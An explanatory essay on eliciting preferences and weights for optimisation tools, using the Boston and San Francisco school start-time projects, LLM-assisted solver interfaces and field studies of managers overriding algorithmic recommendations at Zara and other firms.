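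The method can also change the order of two options when someone adds a third, as Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed out in 1983. Suppose depot X is 3 times as good as depot Y on speed, Y is 4 times as good as X on cost, and the two aims have equal weight. The original method divides each score by the total for that aim, so Y wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Now add a depot identical to Y. The totals change, and X wins with 0.356 against 0.322 for each of the others. Dividing by the best score on each aim instead of the total prevents this particular reversal.

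### Learning preferences from behaviour

When people answer questions inconsistently, inferring what they want from what they do can also mislead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

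Their model applies the idea to an online platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive side pulls the user straight on to the next. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to leave. The thoughtful side gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and there is a probability $q$ after each item that it still wants more. Every item also takes up time worth $W$ elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare from the thoughtful side's point of view, and derive

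$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The second term in each formula covers the time after the thoughtful side has had enough. That time lengthens the session but reduces the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the thoughtful side keeps the user off the platform altogether. With $q = 0.9$, $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

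| Pull of each item on the impulsive side ($p$) | Average session (items) | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts $p$ to maximise session length will set it to five-sixths, the point at which the user gets no benefit from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length always has this result when $p$ is the only thing that changes. Other changes can lengthen sessions and also benefit the user. If the platform improved its content so that $q$ rose to 0.92 and $v$ to 1.52, with $p$ at zero, sessions would lengthen from 10 items to 12.5 and the benefit would rise from 5 to 6.5. Raising $p$ to 0.71 instead would also produce sessions of 12.5 items, but the benefit would be only 2.5, so the platform can't tell the two changes apart from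 session length alone.

This model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real platforms are in the bad case, but its lesson applies to any tool trained on past behaviour. The designer of an ordering tool that learned its objective from the orders of Schweitzer and Cachon's students would have to decide whether the students wanted to order near average demand or did so by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because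 one can always define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what the person wants. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some absurd explanations are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that their only aim is to do exactly what they do and they pursue it perfectly. A realistic account, with ordinary goals and a list of human biases, takes longer to write down. For every realistic account, there is also one of similar length in which the person wants the exact opposite but systematically acts against those wants, which produces the same behaviour. The simplicity argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming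 language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable. The basic result that behaviour fits any reward function does not need this assumption.

Suppose a buyer in the newsvendor problem orders 180 items when 225 would maximise expected profit. The buyer may want profit but have anchored on average demand. Or the buyer may be optimising perfectly but feel every item of mismatch between order and demand as a loss of 9 francs, which makes 180 the best order under the regret formula from the previous section. Watching the same buyer order at a higher cost helps tell these explanations apart only if one assumes that the buyer's dislike of mismatch stays the same across products. That assumption is reasonable, but it can't be proved from the orders alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and conclude that every method of inferring preferences from behaviour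 needs some.

### Ratings that change

Direct ratings can change over time, as can preferences inferred from behaviour. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher rated six ideas written by AI and one written by people. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers had not been told that any idea would be repeated.

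Ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the rounds. One researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points on the ten-point quality scale to be confidently distinguished from noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so there may have been no general shift.

Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to pick new ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but ratings of the one idea that each person saw in both rounds rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that repeated idea, the gain became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval is wide enough that a modest real gain remains possible, and the correction adds considerable noise because it relies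 on only one idea per person.

The researchers' trade-offs were more stable than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much originality, clarity and the other criteria contributed to the overall rating. This is encouraging for anyone setting weights, because an optimiser needs the trade-offs between aims but does not need to account for a general tendency to rate everything higher in March than in February.

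### Finding an objective that is good enough

Asking more than once is the simplest remedy, and it works well against noise but much less well against bias. If four independent ratings by the same researcher were averaged, the standard formula predicts that reliability would rise from 0.59 to about 0.85. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 14 paid students gave each answer three times and still contradicted themselves, because their prices were biased in the same direction every time. Given what Loomes and Pogrebna found, repeating choices is more useful than repeating prices. Repeated choices also show how firm a preference is, because they reveal the range over which a person wavers, and that range describes the preference more accurately than a single number. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna describe, one person was offered a bet with a two-thirds chance of winning a varying sum and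 a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. He always refused when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16, but in between he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused.

Consistency checks can catch contradictions like the manager's 2, but someone has to take the contradiction back to the manager. Software that adjusts the answers until they agree, without telling the manager, picks only one of the possible repairs. The check should also compare answers given by different methods, such as pricing and choosing. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 70% of the students never priced a safer bet above its riskier partner. Their prices looked consistent until they were compared with the students' choices.

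Another approach is to model the bias and remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that estimates people's preferences together with particular biases, such as a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. The baker's two decisions can be used in this way. Postponing the service on the day means that $120\beta\delta$ is less than 100. Choosing the early date when deciding a month ahead means that $120\delta$ is more than 100. $\beta$ must therefore be below 1, so ordinary impatience can't explain both decisions. This conclusion holds only if the formula describes the baker and nothing else changed during the month. The approach works best for a bias that other evidence has established, and for decisions that a firm can observe both in advance and on the day.

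When the weights remain uncertain, the tool can optimise over a range of them. In the table of delivery plans, A is best under one set of weights and B under the other. A's worst shortfall from the best plan is 5.8 points and B's is 7.7. Plan C is never more than 1.7 points behind, and because the totals are linear in the weights, that also holds for every mixture of the two sets. A firm that can't decide between them loses little by choosing C. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst shortfall is called minimising the maximum regret. The result depends on the range of weights. If the manager might really care more about speed than cost, as in the last of the possible repairs, C could fall 10 points behind and B would become the safest choice. People can also compare the plans directly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that this was done with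 San Francisco's school timetables. Boston did not do enough of it before its optimised timetable met protests in 2017.

The most direct remedy is to ask about outcomes instead of abstract importance. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) did this for a hypothetical programme offering free rides to court to people who can be jailed for missing a hearing. Spending each dollar where it prevents the most missed hearings favours people who live near the courthouse. Using records from Santa Clara County, California, they estimated that spending a $50,000 budget this way would provide an average of $6.86 per White client but $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

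They then surveyed 297 Americans about an invented county with Black and White clients, in which the Black clients lived further from the court. Respondents chose among five ways of dividing the budget after seeing how many people each would keep out of jail. All five were efficient, meaning no other division with the same spending on Black clients would have kept more people out of jail. Some respondents saw the list in ascending order and others in descending, to limit anchoring on the first option. Most were willing to give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients.

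Such a choice can be turned into a weight. In a simple version of their objective, the tool maximises

$$\text{court appearances} - \lambda \times \text{spending gap between groups}.$$

Suppose someone would give up 20 appearances to narrow the gap from $4 to $3 a person, but would not give up another 50 to narrow it to $2. Then $\lambda$ is between 20 and 50 appearances per dollar. The tool can test values in this range, and the person never has to say how important fairness is. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show how linear programming can find the best policy for objectives of this kind, which takes a second or two for problems with 1,000 types of client.

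Asking about outcomes avoids meaningless importance ratings, but a choice among five options can still depend on which five the designer picked. The survey also asked each person about a county they would never live in. Asking the same people again with different options would show how stable their answers are.

It also doesn't settle whose answer to use. Preferences in the survey varied widely within each party, while the Democratic and Republican averages were similar, so an average weight would suit many people in both parties badly. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) lists this aggregation problem, along with uncertainty and subjectivity, among the obstacles to choosing actions by their outcomes. An agency can at least run the tool with the weights of different groups, including the clients who need the rides, and see whether the recommended policy changes. If it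 does, whoever is responsible for the programme should choose between the groups' weights.

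## Letting decision-makers compare near-optimal solutions

Decision-makers struggle to judge weights before seeing the plans they produce. An optimisation tool can instead offer them many good plans, so that they work out what they care about by comparing the options. Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to reset school start times. Some of the same researchers worked on both projects, but Boston dropped its new times within weeks, while San Francisco was still using its new times in 2025–26.

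### Boston's new start times

One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so start times affect a district's transport costs. They also affect sleep, and in 2017 about 74% of Boston's high school students started before 8 a.m. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the model they built for the city. It scores a timetable on several aims, combines the scores using weights, and improves the timetable by re-optimising a few randomly chosen schools at a time.

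The city's consultation had identified four main aims: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and lower spending on buses, to free money for classrooms. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between aims like these. The timetable the district chose would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%.

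The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the new policy in December 2017, before families saw the new start times. The plan changed start times at 84% of schools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), and some families with children of different ages faced three separate bus schedules. Civil rights groups also objected, because poorer households would find it hardest to adjust. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. The Henderson School, which teaches many children with serious medical needs, would move from 8:30 to 7:15, although the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. The district offered no way to recalculate the start time of a single school.

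On 22 December the superintendent withdrew the new times. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The four main aims had not included keeping schools close to their existing times. Boston had held 17 community meetings and collected more than 10,000 survey responses, but The Regulatory Review points out that the consultations didn't make clear how families' schedules would change, or let families try the model.

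### San Francisco's method

San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help in December 2020. A new state law required middle and high schools to start later by July 2022. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes what the three researchers built. In a talk with the same title, Lian divided the method into a fast algorithm, a large and varied set of near-optimal solutions, and an interface for exploring them.

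The researchers first made the model faster. With 133 schools and three possible start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30), there are $3^{133}$ timetables, or about $3 \times 10^{63}$. The Boston model took 30 minutes to produce one optimised timetable, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works. For San Francisco, the researchers used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. An official could therefore try an idea and see the result in the same meeting.

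The researchers then narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables. If $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost, a plan $x$ is near-optimal when

$$C(x) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,C^*,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra cost that the organisation will tolerate, such as 0.05 for 5%. There are often many such plans. Even in the bakery example, seven plans come within 10% of the best profit, and they range from three trays of bread to nine. The set also has to be varied, because a thousand timetables that differ at only one school offer almost no choice. One general way to get variety is to solve the problem, add a constraint that the next timetable must differ from all the earlier ones at ten or more schools, and solve it again.

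Officials explored the options in a Google spreadsheet, where they ticked boxes to impose constraints and the tool generated the best timetables that satisfied them. The final plan reflected much more than bus costs. It matched the finishing times of many nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together, and the district also tried to limit changes for elementary schools. Delarue and his co-authors found that officials identified their priorities and constraints much faster with a tool they could use on their own.

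The researchers explain this with a simple model of two teams that depend on each other's progress. The officials can't solve the problem themselves, so they rely on the researchers, who don't know what matters until the officials tell them. In the model, reducing each team's dependence on the other helps more than making either team faster. They conclude that better interactive tools are a better investment than faster algorithms, although the San Francisco tool needed a fast algorithm to be interactive.

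The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) was willing to give up some savings for its other aims. Its *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* says that the most dramatic changes could have saved $5.1 million a year, but that the district developed a plan expected to save about $3 million. The savings turned out larger, at more than $5 million a year according to Delarue and colleagues. All 133 schools received an updated schedule in 2021, but SFUSD (2021) announced that 48 would keep their old start time and only 15 would move by an hour or more.

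### The survey and other explanations

Delarue and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff as evidence that the approach worked, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says a majority approved of the changes. But 27,000 may be the number of people invited, because Shrey Patel's *Surprise?*, a student poster on the survey, counts 6,304 responses. That would be a response rate of 23%, which is plausible because rates at individual schools ranged from under 10% to almost 50%.

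Average satisfaction reported on the poster was 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral. It was 4.09 among parents whose school got their first choice of start time, 2.73 for a second choice and 1.84 for a third. The answers therefore mostly reflect whether people got the time they wanted, and they reveal little about how the district chose it. The survey was voluntary and, as SFUSD (2022) explained beforehand, covered only elementary and K–8 schools, so it left out the high schools, whose students' sleep was a main reason for the law. Without a similar survey from before the change, the results also can't show whether satisfaction rose.

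San Francisco had other advantages over Boston. The state law meant that its middle and high schools had to change their schedules. Because the pandemic had closed classrooms, families had not followed their old schedules for more than a year, which probably weakened any status quo bias. San Francisco's researchers had also learned from Boston's mistakes. The smaller changes to start times may also explain the calmer reaction, but they may be a result of the method, since officials could see what they would give up to keep start times stable.

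Exploring trade-offs can't fully explain the different outcomes in San Francisco and Boston, because Boston's officials explored them too. It is also unclear how much families took part in San Francisco. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) lists parents among the people who used the tools, but the district's own account mentions only staff and leaders. Results also vary between cities. Atlanta changed its plan for earlier high school starts after protests, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, while St. Paul moved 21 elementary schools an hour earlier to make room for later high school starts, according to Star Tribune's *St. Paul schools flip start times so teenagers can sleep in*. Evidence from two cities shows that San Francisco's method can work, but not that Boston would have kept its timetable if it had used that method.

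### The Pareto frontier

The general name for this approach is interactive multi-objective optimisation. It discards bad plans without requiring anyone to decide how much each aim matters. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of plans that no other plan dominates.

Suppose a district has two neighbourhoods, North and South, and wants to limit both its bus costs and the number of families whose school starts much earlier than before:

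| Timetable | Bus cost | Northern families with a much earlier start | Southern families with a much earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.0 million | 0 | 2,000 |
| B | $10.1 million | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| C | $10.2 million | 2,000 | 0 |
| D | $10.3 million | 2,100 | 100 |

C dominates D, so nobody needs to consider D. The other three are on the frontier, and their costs differ by at most 2%. A puts the whole burden on the South, C puts it all on the North, and B splits it. A tool that minimised cost would return A, and the district might never learn that it could split the burden for another $100,000.

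Weighting the objectives would not reveal B either. A and C average $10.1 million in cost and 1,000 affected families in each neighbourhood. B costs the same but affects 1,100 in each, so with any positive weights its total is worse than the average of A's and C's, and at least one of them beats it. This can happen whenever the options are separate plans that can't be blended. The district can find B by setting a limit instead: the cheapest timetable that gives no more than 1,200 families in either neighbourhood a much earlier start.

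In an interactive system, the tool shows one or more plans, and the user tightens a limit, relaxes another or rules something out. The tool then solves the problem again, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied. This resembles Simon's account of satisficing, because users adjust their aspiration levels as they learn what is possible, but the tool can keep them close to the frontier while they search.

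Sometimes no plan meets all of the limits. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo worked with San Francisco's school district to draw zones within which families could choose a school. No map met all of the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance between zones. Staff often could not say in advance how much imbalance they would accept, so the researchers generated maps under different limits for them to compare. Dividing the city into six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. Dividing it into 18 zones put many more students within half a mile of their school.

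Some experimental evidence supports interactive tools of this kind. Prenzel and Ringwelski tested interactive features for scheduling software with 35 people over 105 hours and found that the features improved the quality and practicability of the schedules.

### Asking a solver "what if"

Language models now let people question a solver's plan in ordinary words. OptiGuide, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, answers "what if" questions about the results of an optimisation. Someone might ask what would happen if Everett Middle School started at 8:40. If $x_{q,t}$ equals 1 when school $q$ starts at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, the question becomes the constraint

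$$x_{\text{Everett},\,8{:}40} = 1.$$

Running the solver again with this constraint shows how much the change adds to the cost. Later systems added explanations and sensitivity analysis, which measures how the result changes when an input does. Drossman and colleagues point out that people can use these tools to ask questions about an existing model, but not to build one from vague preferences.

Drossman and colleagues tested that harder task on a ten-school version of the San Francisco problem, mostly in the summer of 2025. They used language models to play 436 parents, principals and other users. Each simulated user had a hidden score for every timetable, based on the start time at one school, the largest number of students starting at once, and the average change from current times. Another language model had to find a good timetable by talking to the user and running a solver.

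After a single exchange, the best version of the system found a timetable with the user's highest possible score in 17% of cases. This rose to 26% when the researchers told users to share everything at the start, and to 65% with a full conversation. Users often raised a concern only after seeing a timetable that made it a problem, much as Boston's families did.

The researchers also compared four designs, all using the language model GPT-4.1:

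| Design | Conversations that reached the highest score |
|---|---|
| Model writes its own code, with no description of the problem | 31% |
| Model writes code and has a description of the problem | 50% |
| Same, with the solver's output turned into a readable timetable | 55% |
| Model uses four ready-made tools instead of code | 65% |

When the model wrote code, it could make errors that users could not see. In one conversation, it offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal of Everett agreed. The model then exempted another school, McCoppin, from the rule that every school must have a start time. The four ready-made tools prevent this because they only allow the model to fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of an aim, set a limit on an aim, or remove a constraint added earlier. When the principal asked the version with these tools to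 keep Everett at 9:30 with less disruption elsewhere, it replied that the average change could not go below 16 minutes.

With GPT-5, the basic design improved to 45%, while the one with ready-made tools stayed about level at 63%. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further on a problem this small. The test also favours the ready-made tools, because they cover exactly the three things the simulated users cared about. A Boston parent with children at two schools might want both to start at similar times, whatever the times are. None of the four tools can express that preference, but a model writing code could.

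### Biases that browsing can add

The first plan a planner sees can become an anchor. In the example above, a planner who starts with timetable A will see B as costing an extra $100,000 and disrupting 1,100 northern families. A planner who starts with C will see B as saving $100,000 and sparing 900 northern families, but disrupting 1,100 southern ones. Loss aversion could push these planners towards different choices. A designer can reduce the effect by showing several plans together and by varying which appears first, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did with the order of options in their survey.

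People may also stop too early. In Drossman and colleagues' test, about 35% of conversations with the best design ended because the simulated user was satisfied or could not see how to make progress, even though it could check that a better timetable existed, which a real official can't do. The researchers also scored each conversation by the best timetable that came up at any point, whether or not the user would have chosen it. But the simulated users were language models following instructions, so the test can't show how often tired or busy people would stop.

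Decision-makers who stop looking early can still find a good plan if the plans they see are varied. Suppose someone looks at $n$ plans picked at random from a large set and can reliably recognise the best of them. On average, that plan will be better, by the person's own standards, than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the whole set, which is 91% for ten plans and 97% for thirty. The calculation does not hold if the tool shows similar plans one after another.

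Showing more plans could backfire through choice overload, in which too many options make people choose badly or not at all. In an experiment Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, against 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, with large differences between studies. Most of these experiments involved consumer choices, so they are weak evidence about officials who spend weeks on a timetable. San Francisco's officials also didn't have to read thousands of timetables, because each box they ticked removed the ones that broke a constraint. But a filter with a strict limit can hide a plan that misses it by one minute and is better in every other way. A tool can guard against this by also showing the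 best plan that narrowly fails each limit.

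## Why people override good recommendations, and what it costs

San Francisco's officials helped shape their timetable before they adopted it. More often, a tool gives a finished recommendation to people who had no part in producing it, and they decide whether to follow it. Researchers use the term "adherence" for the share of recommendations that people follow.

### Zara's markdown tool

Twice a year Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, marks down its unsold clothes in a clearance sale that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. In each country, one manager updates the prices, normally every week. Similar clothes with the same clearance price form a category, such as all the basic skirts now selling at €19.99. The manager can lower a category's price or merge it with another category, but can't raise prices or split merged categories.

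Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe a tool they built with Zara's pricing team. It forecasts demand at different prices, updates the forecast as sales come in, and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In 2008 Zara tested it in all its Belgian and Irish stores, using other countries to control for outside influences. The tool raised clearance revenue by about 6% compared with the old manual process.

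Zara then introduced the tool country by country and left the final decision to the managers. Their bonuses rose with revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced to. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined what they did in the winter sale of 2010:

| Manager's decision | 34 countries where Zara owned the stores | 22 franchise countries |
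|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers in the first group of countries had to use the tool but could change the prices it recommended, while franchise managers could ignore it altogether. In both groups, managers most often overrode the tool by cutting a price when it had not recommended a cut, or by cutting further than it recommended. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9%.

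### The old rule of thumb

Before the tool arrived, managers relied on a weekly report that projected when each category would sell out:

$$\text{run-out week} = \text{current week} + \frac{\text{remaining stock}}{\text{weekly sales}}.$$

Managers usually cut the price if the run-out week fell after the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. There was no official target, but most managers hoped to sell at least 90% of the stock.

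This rule can lose money. Suppose that in week 4 of a 12-week sale, 600 skirts are left and are selling at €20 each at a rate of 50 a week. The run-out week is 4 + 600/50 = 16, so under the rule the manager should cut the price. If the manager keeps it at €20, the remaining eight weeks bring in €8,000, and a wholesaler buys the last 200 at, say, €3 each, for a total of €8,600. If clearing all 600 skirts in time requires a price of €13, the cut brings in only €7,800. The cut makes more money only if all 600 would sell in time at a price above about €14.33.

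Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found signs that managers were still using the rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers overrode 39.0% of recommendations on average, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points higher for each extra week of projected stock. In franchises, the average was 53.6% and the difference per week was 1.0 point. Overrides were also larger when stock was projected to last longer. These estimates allow for differences between countries, product groups and weeks of the sale.

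For each extra price category within a product group, the chance of an override rose by 2.6 percentage points in Zara's own countries but fell by 1.5 points in franchises, where the evidence is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers left the harder problems to the tool. Managers for Zara's own stores worked side by side at its headquarters and may have felt they had to prove themselves when the workload rose. When managers in either group overrode the tool, they typically ended up with one price category fewer than it recommended.

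This looks like status quo bias. The tool's screen may have contributed, because its designers had copied the layout of the old reports, which kept stock levels and run-out times prominent. But these findings are associations in company records, and managers may also have the most private information about slow-selling stock. Merging categories also saves managers time, which the tool doesn't account for. The 2008 experiment is good evidence that the tool's prices were better on average than those from the old process, but it can't show that any particular override was a mistake.

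### Two changes to Zara's display

In summer 2011 Zara added a revenue measure to the screen to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue. It showed the clearance sale's revenue so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. The measure had no detectable effect on adherence.

In summer 2012 Zara began showing managers, for comparison, their own figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchises then rose by an estimated 9.5 percentage points from a baseline of 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers could not tell whether a figure of 40 was good or bad until they had something to compare it with. They doubt that the comparison worked merely by reminding managers that the tool existed, because the earlier change would have done that too.

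The estimate comes from comparing the change in franchises with the change in Zara's own countries over the same period. Zara changed the screen everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, and anything else that affected only franchises in 2012 could have contributed. Managers in Zara's own countries had helped to design the new screen and may also have responded to it. If they did, the comparison understates its effect.

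Adherence rose 15.3 points among franchises that had been in the lowest quarter and fell 4.7 points among those that had been in the highest. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, because a franchise with unusually low or high adherence in one sale tends to be closer to average in the next. Average adherence across all countries was still below 70% after both changes. Zara's revenue measure also improved between 2010 and 2013, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the display.

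### What overrides cost

To measure the cost of overrides, a firm has to carry out some of the recommendations that people rejected. An American chain of car-parts stores did this with a tool that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores, using local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The chain's buyers could keep a flagged part, and they overrode 71.24% of the tool's recommendations, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022).

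Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found that overriding reduced profitability by 5.77%. The chain honoured the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

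The average covers large differences between products. Overriding raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. A new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from. While the cars that use it are under warranty, owners go to dealers for repairs, so the chain sells few of these parts. But the manufacturers who supply the dealers know how well the part is selling, and buyers told the researchers that they talked to suppliers all the time.

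Buyers lacked the evidence to learn where their overrides lost money. A buyer who keeps a part sees its sales, but not what another product would have earned in the same space. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan have modelled a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor learns whether a machine was right about a biopsy only by doing one. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the result, even a perfectly rational decision-maker may never learn how good the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

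Overrides can be more damaging when decisions depend on each other. Suppose a tool recommends a small order today because it plans a large one tomorrow. A buyer who accepts the first recommendation and rejects the second may run out of stock, even though following either the tool's plan or the buyer's own habits throughout would have avoided it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in such problems, even rare overrides can produce far worse results than the tool or the person would alone.

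However, overriding does not always lose money on average. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and category managers can replace them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, all with overrides that Zalando's software predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking those overrides raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit.

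In the second experiment, overrides that the software predicted would do well did increase profits. The prediction used only the difference in expected profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. Category managers follow fashion closely and often know about a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they propose the same discount in every country even though demand differs, whereas the algorithm can set a separate price for each country.

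### Rejecting advice that conflicts with experience

Personal experience can also make people distrust a recommendation. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform whose software recommended where to wait for the next passenger. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their past experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else. Drivers with more experience, and those who had got good results from the software, copied their peers less and followed the advice more.

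A driver's own experience is real evidence, but there may be too little of it to rely on. Suppose a driver finds a passenger within ten minutes 70% of the time at the recommended spot and 60% of the time at their usual spot. After five tries at each, the usual spot has a 25% chance of being ahead, and there is a 25% chance of a tie. Half of drivers would therefore have no reason from their own records to prefer the recommended spot. Unlike an individual driver, the platform can combine data from thousands of trips.

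The drivers may also have had a good reason to be wary. The platform used its software to make the whole system efficient, and sending one driver to a quiet area can shorten passengers' waits without raising that driver's income. A driver who overrides such a recommendation may have a different goal from the platform's, rather than a mistaken view of where the passengers are.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

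A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made algorithm aversion a widely studied subject. In its first experiment, participants and a statistical model used the same information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants saw how the model did on practice cases before choosing whether their bonus would depend on its predictions or their own.

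About two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, and many rejected it even after seeing it beat them. They had also seen it make errors, and people lost confidence in the model more quickly than in themselves when both made mistakes. In a later experiment in the same paper, the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. Again, people who had seen the model's errors were less likely to choose it, which pride in their own judgement can't explain.

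In 2018 the same researchers reported that a little control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. Participants had to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. Roughly three-quarters chose it when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. About 70% chose the model whether the limit was 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, compared with just under half of those who could not change the predictions.

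In a field experiment with a vending-machine business, Kawaguchi (*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*) found that workers were generally reluctant to take an algorithm's advice about which drinks to stock, but more willing when the algorithm incorporated their own forecasts.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from people, which seems to contradict Dietvorst's conclusion. In one experiment, participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess towards it, and those who believed it came from people moved 30%. Someone whose first guess was 150 pounds would therefore move to about 156 in the first case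 and 154 in the second. Logg and her colleagues called the effect algorithm appreciation, and found it again in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction.

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different situations. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes and used its advice to adjust their own estimates, whereas Dietvorst's had to choose between two sets of predictions. Logg and her colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the advice less weight than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

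Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review later studies suggesting that aversion to algorithms is also stronger when outcomes are uncertain and when a task seems subjective. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a financial-market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which people were more averse to human advisers than to an algorithm. Participants rejected advice from human experts who might betray them, and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject an algorithm's advice when the monetary risk was the same, and any initial aversion to it soon faded.

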